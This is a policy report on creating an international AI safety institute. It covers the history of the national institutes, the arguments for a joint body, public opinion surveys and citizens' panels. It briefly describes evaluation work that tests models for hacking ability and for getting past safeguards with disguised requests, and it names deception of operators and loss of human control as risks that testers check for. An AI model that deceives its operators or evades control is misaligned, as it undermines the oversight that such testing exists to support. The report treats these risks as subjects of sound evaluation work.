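# An International AI Safety Institute: Public Expectations, Mandate, Design and Staffing

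## What an AI safety institute is and what an international one would add

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada and others followed. An international AI safety institute would do the same work, but several states would found and run it together. No such body exists, though there are national institutes, a network that links ten of them or their equivalents, a UN scientific panel, and a growing number of proposals to go further.

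### Testing a model before its release

An institute's main activity is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model would help someone break into a company's computers. She builds a sealed copy of a small office network, leaves one known flaw in it, tells the model to get in, and repeats the attempt fifty times. Then she switches on the developer's safeguards and tries again, first with a plain request and then with a disguised one. Two successes would be useful evidence if the previous model never got in, but fifty failures would be weaker evidence, because a better-worded instruction might have worked.

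The UK government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Its early tests were to cover whether a system could help criminals and weapon-makers, how it might affect society, how strong its safeguards were, and whether it might act in ways that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), compared this work with the American crash tests that award cars up to five stars. A company might welcome a public tester because a good result helps to sell the product, but the British institute had already declined to give ratings like these.

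The models in question are frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time. A model can drop out of this category without changing, because better ones appear. To test a frontier model before its release, an institute needs the developer's permission, called pre-deployment access, which the developer can withhold. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the AI company Anthropic let the British institute evaluate its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that the American institute also received the results. The paper also cites press reports that other companies had not given the British institute the access it wanted, though the institute denied this.

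### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the first wave, and found that all three were technical bodies inside government that worked only on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Their mix of research, standards work and cooperation with others varied a good deal, but evaluation was part of all of it. By October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial evaluations, while the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development and planned to draw on other institutes' tests.

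Araujo and colleagues regard the lack of regulatory power as mostly an advantage. It kept the institutes small, expert and free of the procedures that come with handing out budgets or issuing orders. Being part of government still gave the institutes some leverage, because a company that refused to cooperate risked stricter rules later. It probably also gave them access to sensitive information that a private tester could not get. Araujo and colleagues concede, however, that an agency with both expertise and regulatory power might write better rules.

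Four other kinds of body are easily mistaken for an AI safety institute. The first is a scientific panel, which summarises existing research. One example is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Its founders asked for a synthesis of existing studies, with no policy recommendations. Ministers can learn from such a report what the literature supports, but not what a model due out next month will do. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on an expert workshop and concluded that no single institution or process could lead even this kind of synthesis, partly because AI's effects are harder to measure than those of climate change and more entangled in rivalry between states.

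A network coordinates national bodies and depends on them for its laboratories and staff. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes technical rules that firms and governments may adopt, and it moves slowly because it must consult many parties. Institutes supply standards bodies with test methods. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where the institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. A regulator issues binding orders. In 2024 the EU AI Office was the only institute-like body with a direct tie to regulation, since it enforces the EU's AI Act and also represents the EU in the network of institutes.

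### From 2023 to the renamings of 2025

- **October and November 2023.** Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, announced the British institute on 26 October in a speech that the UK government published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He launched it on 2 November, as the Bletchley summit closed. The American announcement came during the summit, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023).
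- **May 2024.** At a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed the text that the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It expressed a "shared ambition" to build a network and imposed no duties on anyone.
- **November 2024.** The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) met for the first time, in San Francisco. Its members were nine countries and the EU. Kenya had come in, while Germany and Italy, which had both signed in Seoul, had no seats of their own.
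- **February 2025.** The British body became the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025.** The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **December 2025.** The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

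Within ten months, the word "safety" had disappeared from all three names. Accounts differ on how much else changed. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and dropped bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change", but its founding paper of 2023 had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test. Loss of control remained a concern. Ten days after the renaming, a ministerial statement in the record kept by Parallel Parliament (2025) warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of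 the industry, objected to the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI.

The American institute's mandate changed more. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also assesses the AI systems of "adversaries" and represents American interests abroad against what the department calls burdensome foreign regulation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.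 MacKenzie's view fits the testing work better, but Carvao's fits the institute's purpose better, because a body instructed to oppose foreign rules is no longer only a technical one.

Of the traits that Araujo and colleagues described, the institutes have kept their technical staff, their place inside government and their lack of regulatory power, but their brief has changed. In both countries, a new government redirected the institute less than two years after the previous government founded it. That should worry any state that relies on British or American tests because it has none of its own. An international body would be harder for one government to redirect, though its members could still cut its funding or withdraw.

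### The case for an international body

The usual argument has five steps, and they do not all lead to the same place.

AI developers judge their own products. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised that developers would stop "marking their own homework". Independent testing still depended on companies' goodwill in November 2026, when seven of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a text in Paris supporting independent assessments. Libnanews, in *International security of the AI* (2026), found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. This supports having a public body test models, but a national one would be enough. It might even do better, since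 companies grant access partly because the government asking for it could legislate, and an international institute would have no legislature behind it. The argument for a joint body therefore depends on doubting that a government will test its own leading companies impartially. CAISI's task list gives some reason for that doubt.

Another argument for an international institute is that companies release a model in many countries at once, so a flaw that testers miss in one country reaches users in all of them. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the British institute, said when the Network changed its name that evaluation therefore "has to be global too". But "global" can mean that institutes warn each other promptly, which takes an agreement and a secure channel, or that they test together in a single institution. Most of the argument supports only the first, which is closer cooperation. However,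 companies may not want sensitive details of their models to circulate among many governments. One institute with one set of security rules might reassure them, though it would also give thieves a single target.

The economic argument for an international institute is that knowledge everyone can use tends to be underfunded. Suppose a new testing method costs £10 million to develop and is worth £3 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain £30 million, but a country that counts only its own £3 million will not pay the full cost. It is less clear how badly this problem affects AI safety research, since Britain committed about £100 million on its own and then made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. Britain may be unusual, because the American institute had $10 million for 2024/2025. CSIS expects economies of scale when institutes pool resources and expertise.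 This supports joint funding, but a common fund that makes grants to existing laboratories would provide that as well as a new institute would.

Reducing duplication is a weak reason to found an international institute. Araujo and colleagues worry that each additional institute running the same general tests will add less than the last, but the remedies they propose are forms of cooperation. Countries could specialise, with Japan and the Netherlands, for instance, working on the governance of computing power because of their place in the chip supply chain, or small neighbours could share a regional institute. Araujo and colleagues also note that some repetition is useful, since a second team may catch what the first missed. A joint institute would reduce duplication only if the national ones shrank, and governments that have just tied theirs to national security are unlikely to allow that.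 In July 2026 the Atlantic Council made the more general objection that the world has plenty of organisations but too few ways for them to work together. It argued for common incident reports and shared methods within a federation of institutes, much as the internet runs on common standards without a central authority.

The strongest reason for an international institute is that most states cannot test AI models at all. In October 2024 every institute belonged to a high-income country or the EU. Kenya's entry widened the Network slightly, but the Network's nine countries and the EU's members together still make up only 35 of the 193 UN member states. The rest use models that others have built and checked, often with tests that take little account of their languages or circumstances. In September 2026 more than 20 leaders called for trusted evaluation capacity across the world's regions (*World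 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, Hindustan Times, 2026). Closer cooperation among existing institutes does little for these countries, because a state with no testers has little to offer in exchange and no seat from which to request a particular test. A jointly owned institute could give them that seat. Regional institutes might too, if someone funded them and developers gave them access to their models.

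This reason holds only if membership is wide. China, one of the leading developers, has no seat in the Network and has pressed for cooperation to run through the UN, where developing countries also have a voice. But Araujo and colleagues attribute much of the first institutes' success to their being small and quick, which large multilateral organisations seldom are. They suggest combining the institutes' technical skill with the legitimacy of an organisation such as the UN, but accept that this could slow the institutes down.

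## What surveys show about public support and trust

Supporters of an international institute expect people in many countries to trust its findings. Since 2023, pollsters have usually asked the public about AI testing, regulation or trust in general, and seldom about a joint international body. Large majorities want someone to test and oversee powerful AI. People in several countries also lean slightly towards international rules, but in the United States the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded.

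### Support for a government-backed institute in 2023

The UK government tested public opinion on an AI safety institute shortly before it announced its own. For the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, the polling firm Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) between 9 and 13 October 2023. It asked whether they would support a "government-backed AI safety institute" that tested whether powerful AI was safe. Support ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, and was 62% in the UK.

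The poll's published summary does not describe the institute as international. Respondents who said yes may well have pictured a body in their own country, so the poll is evidence of support for national institutes in nine fairly rich countries. It was also taken before most people could have heard of such an institute, and it mentioned no drawbacks, such as the cost or a delay to new products.

Deltapoll also asked whether independent experts should test powerful AI. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. It was higher than support for a government-backed tester by 14 percentage points in the UK and eight in Japan. Part of the gap may be due to wording, since one question asked about agreement and the other about support. Still, the gap suggests that some people who want testing are less sure that a government should be behind it.

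Fear of AI does not fully explain the support, since people can apparently like a technology and still want a public body to check it. In nearly all of the nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, which are close to the dangers the British institute set out to test for. But Italy, where support was highest, was one of three countries where the largest group of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks.

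### American polls that name an international agency

The Program for Public Consultation (2024), a polling group at the University of Maryland, asked Americans whether the US should work to establish an international agency to oversee and regulate all large-scale AI projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy and weapons. It told them that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, had called for such an organisation. The group gives people a briefing and the arguments on each side before asking for their view, whereas an ordinary poll relies on first impressions. Overall, the 3,610 registered voters surveyed were in favour of the US working to establish the agency.

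An agency that regulates every large AI project would be much more powerful than a safety institute. Many people who want such an agency would presumably accept a testing institute as a first step, but some might think that a body without regulatory powers is a waste of money. The two famous names in the description may also have raised support.

In a second poll, from July and August 2025, 74% of 1,202 adults wanted the US to work for a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban (Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Support was almost the same among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). The University of Maryland reports that overall support was 81% in 2024, but some of the fall may come from the change of sample, since the 2024 poll covered registered voters and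 the 2025 poll covered all adults.

This result is hard to interpret because the question asked about a ban and an agency together. Some of the 74% may have wanted the UN to do the monitoring, while others may have wanted the ban and only tolerated the UN's role. The same survey found that 79% favoured government-run tests for AI that makes important decisions about people, for instance in healthcare or banking. Those tests would be American, and they would cover different systems from the frontier models that safety institutes examine.

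### How strongly people prefer international rules

A conjoint experiment gets round the problem of joined questions. Researchers show people pairs of packages whose features vary at random, ask which package they prefer, and calculate from thousands of choices how much each feature mattered. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. One of the pairs looked like this:

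| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Its authors would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would apply at the | national level | international level |

Someone may pick Proposal 1 because they care about safety, trust governments more than companies, or dislike foreign rules, and one choice doesn't show which. But the features varied at random, so international proposals were combined with safety as often as with innovation, and with governments as often as with firms. If people still chose international proposals more often than national ones across all the pairs, then whether a proposal was international or national must have affected their choices.

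Respondents chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg report this gap as 12 points (12.5 before rounding). It is the increase in a proposal's chance of being chosen when its aim changed from innovation to safety and everything else stayed the same, not the difference in how many people prefer safety. Changing a proposal from national to international raised its chance by only 2.9 points, from about 48.5% to 51.5%.

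These figures slightly understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs the two proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If *p* is the percentage of wins for safety when the aims differed, then 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *p* = 56.3, so safety proposals beat innovation proposals about 61% of the time. The same calculation gives about 53% for international proposals over national ones, compared with the 50% expected if people had no preference.

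The average of 53 probably reflects a clear preference for international rules among some respondents more than a slight leaning among everyone. The average would be about the same if one person in twenty chose international rules every time and the other nineteen ignored the level. Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems even if it lost some sovereignty. The preference for international rules was sizeable among people who agreed and essentially absent among those who disagreed.

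The preference for international rules over national ones is also weaker than the preference for safety rules over innovation rules. On the published figures, a proposal for national safety rules written by governments would win about 56% of the time, compared with about 47% for international innovation rules written by governments. Making the safety rules international would raise their score to 59%, the highest of any combination. Founders of an institute would therefore gain more public support from a clear safety purpose than from having many member states.

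Two further details make the result look less settled. The preference for international rules was five points in warfare but only about two in the workplace and in policing. It was also 2.8 points stronger when a topic came third in the questionnaire than when it came first, a difference nearly as large as the average effect. Some respondents seem to have formed their view while answering the questionnaire.

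Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about an international institute. They explained "international" as rules agreed by many countries, without saying who would examine AI models, who would pay or which countries would belong. Their questions covered warfare, policing and work, but not the testing of frontier models. The warfare questions, where international rules did best, are perhaps the closest to tests of whether models can help with weapons or cyber-attacks.

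### Differences between countries

The average across seven countries hides a division that matters a great deal for an international institute. The table gives Lundgren and Tallberg's results in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite option, and an asterisk marks a result too small to distinguish from chance at the usual 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
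|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| UK | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| US | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

People in five countries preferred international regulation of AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, most strongly in warfare, and Americans had no clear preference. An institute would most need to examine companies from China and the United States. As Lundgren and Tallberg point out, people's views on trade and the environment also tend to follow their country's competitive position. People in leading AI powers may see international rules as a limit on their own country, while people elsewhere may see them as a chance to influence systems they already use.

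The figures for Brazil, India and South Africa fit the argument that countries with little testing capacity have the most to gain from a joint body, but they are limited evidence for it. The Indian and South African samples included few people with little education, so the polling company counted some of them 16 or 17 times to compensate. South Africa's result of seven points has a margin of error of about three points either way, so its range overlaps with Germany's result. Brazilians slightly preferred to have technology firms rather than governments write the rules, so their support for international rules may not extend to a body run by governments.

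None of this shows founders how to design an international body, because the only choice was between national and international. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv's experiment in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* compared only international agreements, which varied in the number of participating countries (from 40 to 160), who led the drafting, how the agreement would be enforced, and which problem it addressed. They surveyed 45,135 people in the US, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024.

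In these preliminary results, people wanted many countries to take part, preferred the UN as leader to the US, China, the EU or a pairing of India and Brazil, and favoured agreements with some means of enforcement. The existing Network is small, separate from the UN and unable to enforce anything. Everyone in the experiment had to choose between international agreements, even if they wanted none, so the results are better evidence of which kind of body people would prefer than of whether they want one.

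When Gallego and colleagues asked people directly about their worries, weapons and jobs came up most often. But when people chose between agreements, those on personal data did best. The reason is unclear, though the researchers suggest that people may think international rules would work better for privacy than for other problems. If so, a poll about fears is a poor guide to what people would ask an institute to do.

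### Whom people would trust to be in charge

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 US adults by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, from March and April 2025. When asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% of respondents gave a score of 6 or more out of 10, including 48% who gave 10. The question mentioned the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of such an entity, but no international one.

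Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose an overseer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

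The survey's wording does not fully support Sargent and colleagues' conclusion that many Americans regard international bodies as trustworthy overseers. A body that manages and operates AI would run the systems itself, which no safety institute does. A public-private partnership could be entirely American, so adding the two kinds of partnership together overstates support for international control. Some respondents may also have taken "multinational" to mean multinational companies.

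Sargent and colleagues treat the large "none of the above" vote as a lack of opinion, but it could equally come from people who distrust everyone on the list. *AI Governance*, by Fathom, an American organisation that surveys opinion on AI, describes two earlier surveys in which people wanted guardrails but had little confidence in government or industry to provide them. RAND's own data fit the first reading somewhat better. People who thought American leadership in AI was important were more likely to choose some overseer, and people who care about a subject are more likely to have an opinion about it.

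In a statistical model of people's choices, with each extra point they gave to the importance of monitoring, the odds that they would choose a multinational partnership rather than "none of the above" rose by about 23%. For the US government, the rise was about 12%. So the Americans who most want oversight are relatively open to sharing it with other countries. But worry about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government or private firms, and had no clear effect on the choice of a multinational partnership. Sargent and colleagues think that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by non-American institutions.

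For *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li ran parallel surveys in the US and China about the bodies and governments involved in governing AI. Li found a similar obstacle to global AI governance in both countries: people trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between.

This seems to contradict RAND's finding that respondents preferred partnerships to the US government. The difference is probably that a "multinational partnership" has no named members, so an American can picture one made up of allies, while Li's respondents had to judge particular governments, including their rival's. An institute would eventually have to publish its list of members, and some Americans who like the general idea might then change their minds. China's participation would give an institute a better claim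 to represent the world, but it could reduce trust in the institute among Americans, and US participation could do the same among Chinese people.

UN leadership might reduce the problem, since people in the six-country experiment preferred it to leadership by either power. Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in a wide range of actors, including rivals. But these people were already sympathetic, so the finding does not show that an institute could win over the rest.

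### Low knowledge and the price of support

Most respondents knew little about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three multiple-choice questions, and only about 23% of people answered all of them correctly. One asked which company was known for developing AI: Anthropic, the shipping firm Maersk, the mining company Rio Tinto or the insurer Allianz. People who struggle with that question are unlikely to know what a safety institute does, let alone how an international one would differ from the Network. About 39% also failed an attention check, which told them to ignore the question about news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok".

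This weakens the broad results less than it might appear. People who passed the reading check had slightly stronger preferences than the full sample, so careless answers seem to have made the measured preferences weaker rather than produced them. Those who answered all three knowledge questions correctly preferred safety to innovation about as much as everyone else did. The problem is greater for details such as an institute's membership or powers, on which most people have had no reason to form a view. Briefings like those of the Program for Public Consultation help a little. Citizens' panels, including the UK People's Panel, help more because they give residents time to learn and discuss before they answer.

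Opinion may also have changed since the interviews. The responses in RAND's paper were more than a year old when it came out in July 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg expect views to change as people encounter AI in their own lives, and compare AI with nuclear power, on which opinion has been highly sensitive to major events. Few surveys repeat the same question over several years. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* recommends that governments and research institutions fill this gap.

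Support also depends on what people think they would have to give up. Gallup found that Americans would keep rules for AI safety and security even if development slowed down, although 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. But the US government could satisfy these people with domestic rules and testers, without an international institute.

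Americans are much more divided when international coordination is set against national control. Fathom asked them to choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work, and the US keeping full control of its own path. Coordination won by only 49% to 41%. The question may slightly understate support for a testing institute, because a country can join one without giving up control of its AI policy. It may also overstate support, because "coordination" sounds harmless and doesn't convey that foreign officials could examine an American company's unreleased model.

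People who want their country to lead in AI may still be willing to share oversight. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which draws on the same interviews as the paper on trust, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated their concern about China taking the lead just as high. Many of the same people then chose a partnership as the overseer they trusted most. However, respondents were not asked what they would do if leadership and partnership conflicted.

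That conflict would probably also divide the parties. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans, but only 34% of Democrats, thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. Nearly equal shares of both parties had backed the weapons treaty in 2025, but that proposal was to ban a kind of weapon, and respondents did not have to choose between a UN agency and American leadership. A president who opposed an international institute could present it as that choice, and Republican support might then fall well below the 75% who backed the treaty.

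## What citizens' panels asked for after deliberating

In a citizens' panel, a small group of residents, chosen largely by lot, spends several days learning about AI and debating it before making recommendations. Two panels are most relevant to an international institute. One met in London in November 2023 and put a global governing body first among its recommendations. The other met in Lausanne in November 2025 and asked for a federal office and an independent audit body, but not for an international body. Neither discussed an international AI safety institute by name, and no other panel is known to have done so.

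### How a panel works and what it adds to a poll

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents the Swiss procedure step by step. The centre, part of the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Each received a letter with a link to a questionnaire on AI, which also asked whether the person would spend four days discussing it. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and available, and the organisers drew 40 participants from these.

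The organisers used a weighted draw because volunteers differ from the wider population. In this case, the volunteers were more likely to have a degree than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. Suppose half the volunteers are graduates but only a third of the population is. If each graduate gets half the chance of each non-graduate, about a third of the panel will be graduates. Of the Swiss participants, 37.5% had a degree, compared with 49% of the volunteers. But weights only correct for what the organisers measured. Only about one in 40 of the people they wrote to volunteered, and someone who gives up two weekends to talk about AI probably cares more about public affairs than most people. The participants did vote unusually often.

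On the first day, the panel members heard how AI works and questioned two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard from more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups, which they cut to five on the third day. On the last day, they drafted proposals, debated them in a full session and voted where they disagreed, while an editor revised the text on a large screen.

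Members of citizens' panels write their own proposals, so they can ask for things that a poll's designers didn't think to include. They also hear objections and have to agree on wording with people who see things differently, which makes their conclusions better considered than poll answers.

A panel can't show how many people in the country agree with it. A view held by one person in ten will be missing from about 31% of randomly drawn groups of 11 (0.9¹¹), but from only about 1.5% of groups of 40. Whoever chooses the speakers also considerably influences what members come to see as the problem.

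### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* describes an attempt to bring ordinary people into the debate around the Bletchley summit. The British group, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, organised the panel, and the public-engagement firm Hopkins Van Mil ran the discussions. Oregon's citizen panels, which review proposals before a public vote, were part of the inspiration.

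The organisers recruited 12 people from across England, and 11 took part in the four days in London. They tried out AI tools, questioned scientists one to one and went to the AI Fringe, a programme of events held alongside the summit. They followed the summit itself through updates.

On 3 November 2023, the day after Rishi Sunak launched the British institute, the panel presented seven recommendations. Davies published them in full in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. The first was for a global governing body for AI that would bring together "citizens, impartial experts and governments from across the world". The panel wanted this body to ensure that regulators cooperated and that the global south took part.

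Of all these exercises, this recommendation came closest to an international AI safety institute, but the panel asked for a governing body and mentioned regulation, not testing. It didn't say what powers the body should have or who would pay for it. Testing would presumably be the obvious work for the body's impartial experts. The recommendation is clearest about who should have a seat. It lists citizens first, ahead of experts and governments, and no existing safety institute has given them that kind of place.

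The seventh recommendation, on openness, is more specific about method. Panel members suggested something like an aircraft's black box for AI models. A developer could normally keep its trade secrets, but others could open the record if something went wrong. Crash investigators work in much this way, and the idea would suit an institute that needs evidence from companies reluctant to share it. However, it would help only after an accident, not with testing models before release.

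Two more recommendations would give the public a lasting role. The panel wanted citizens at the centre of decisions about AI in the UK, with scientists, companies and campaigners supplying evidence, and it wanted the People's Panel to continue. Members pointed out that citizens already make life-changing decisions when they serve on juries. The remaining three recommendations dealt with public awareness, retraining for workers (perhaps with money from employers) and a vision of AI that serves human needs.

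Panel members also reviewed the week's events. They welcomed comparisons with nuclear and airline safety, and they wanted to hear more about practical ways to stop AI from becoming a weapon of mass destruction. A safety institute could help with that. But they also wanted more about climate change, the harm social media already does, and the power of the people who build AI. An institute that only tested new models for dangerous abilities would not address most of those concerns.

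Eleven people from one country cannot speak for the world, and they were least qualified to say what the global south would want. The setting may have shaped their requests just as much. They spent the week among people discussing international AI governance, next to a summit on the same subject, so a global body was an obvious thing to ask for. The organisers already believed in public participation, and panel members who had just spent a week being listened to were unlikely to ask for less of it. Their wish for a citizens' role still deserves attention, but a panel with a different host and different events around it might have ranked it lower.

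### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss panel had more participants and a less international setting. The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, but the final text lists 19, some addressed to society at large and the others to policymakers. Four of the proposals would create or support a body of some kind.

| Proposed body | Its task |
|---|---|
| Federal office for AI and new technologies | Define and carry out a political strategy that respects human rights and Swiss values |
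| Independent audit body | Check compliance with ethical rules and good practice, linked to a label |
| Organisations or pools of experts | Advise residents, cantons and regions on training, awareness and risk prevention |
| Federal task force on cybercrime | Bring together members of government, police and independent experts |

The audit body is the closest to a safety institute, since it would be independent and would check AI against set criteria, but it would come with legislation and a label. The Swiss participants apparently wanted a plain answer that a buyer or user could rely on, which the British institute had declined to give.

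The Swiss participants did not propose an international institute. The international elements of their proposals were smaller: more research at home and abroad, a basic legal framework for copyright, and support for using a Swiss label for human-made work in other countries. They also asked politicians, experts and citizens to guide and assess the national strategy together, through means such as audits and further citizens' assemblies. So, like the English panel, they wanted citizens to stay involved after the first round of advice.

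The Swiss assembly did not ask for an international institute, but this does not imply that it rejected the idea. Its first issue was the role of the state in AI "in Switzerland", and the politicians who spoke on the opening day were members of the Swiss parliament. The participants were writing mainly for Swiss institutions, which could set up a federal office but could not found a global body alone. The events surrounding the London panel were international, and so was the panel's first request. The difference between the two panels' requests may reflect what each was invited to consider more than any difference between English and Swiss opinion.

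EPFL's part in the process also calls for some caution. Marcel Salathé, of the EPFL AI Center, gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day. The participants later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. On average, they also left with a more favourable view of AI. In the exit survey, which 39 of the 40 completed, they gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, so they did not feel pushed. But people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out. The participants' demand for an audit body is more convincing because they had generally become more favourable towards AI.

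### What the Swiss survey adds

The survey before the assembly covered many more people and included direct questions about international organisations. Respondents said whom they trusted to develop and use AI responsibly and, separately, who should be mainly responsible for governing it.

| | High trust to develop and use AI responsibly | Should have primary responsibility for governing AI |
|---|---|---|
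| Universities and research institutes | 57% | not reported |
| Swiss authorities or government | 42% | 31% |
| International organisations | 27% | 7% |
| European Union or its regulators | 27% | 8% |
| Technology companies | 10% | 6% |
| Independent oversight bodies | not reported | 17% |

Another 27% did not know who should have primary responsibility. The 27% who trusted international organisations and the 7% who wanted them to have primary responsibility are not directly comparable, because respondents could trust as many organisations as they liked but could choose only one to take the lead in governing AI. Someone who trusts the UN may still want the Swiss government in charge and be happy for an international institute to supply it with test results. So the 7% is stronger evidence against a world regulator for AI than against a shared laboratory.

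Trust in universities might help an institute run by scientists. Independent oversight bodies (the questionnaire's examples were NGOs and expert committees) also got more support as the main governing body than the EU and international organisations combined. An institute that people saw as a scientific body might therefore do better than one they saw as another branch of the UN. This is only an inference, since nobody asked the respondents about testing, and people can trust a university to build AI well without wanting it to judge other people's models.

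Only about 10% of those invited answered the survey. Some people with little interest in a university's letter about AI probably threw it away, so the 57% may be somewhat too high.

Respondents' worries overlap with the work of safety institutes. Malicious uses such as hacking concerned 81% of them, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When they chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 68% picked privacy and about 40% picked preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. The 40% is calculated from the two priorities' shares of all answers, which were 36.4% and 21.3% (68 × 21.3 ÷ 36.4). An institute that ignored personal data would miss the most common priority.

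### A larger online exercise with a different answer

The best evidence against a strong global body comes from a project that OpenAI funded in 2023. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) consulted about 1,000 people through Polis, an online tool where participants vote on short statements and add their own. The international group voted against a "global AI governance agency" and other authorities that would stand above states, but for a permanent global forum on AI regulation.

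This seems to contradict the People's Panel, which wanted a global *governing* body. But the two groups of participants differed greatly. Devine and colleagues recruited through social media, newsletters and professional contacts, and about half of their international group worked in or around AI. People in the industry may be more wary of a powerful agency, either because they know the difficulties involved or because it might regulate them. The threshold for agreement was also low. A statement needed more than five votes, with at least three-quarters on one side, so six people could be enough. International governance was also one of the more divisive topics.

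A safety institute falls between the agency the participants rejected and the forum they liked, because it would have no authority over states but would do more than hold meetings. They might have accepted it, though their votes are not enough to tell.

Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) argues that people around the world share many hopes and fears about AI once they have had a chance to discuss it. The online project supports this for broad priorities, since at least 70% of voters took the same side on 307 of 389 general statements. But when two groups discussed whether AI should adapt its answers to local law and culture, for instance on women's rights, an international youth group reached that level of agreement on only 2 of 51 statements, and a Taiwanese group reached it on 43 of 75. The groups voted on different statements, so the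 comparison is rough, but agreement on values may well be easier within a country than across many. If so, an international institute would find it easier to agree on tests for weapons or hacking than on tests for bias.

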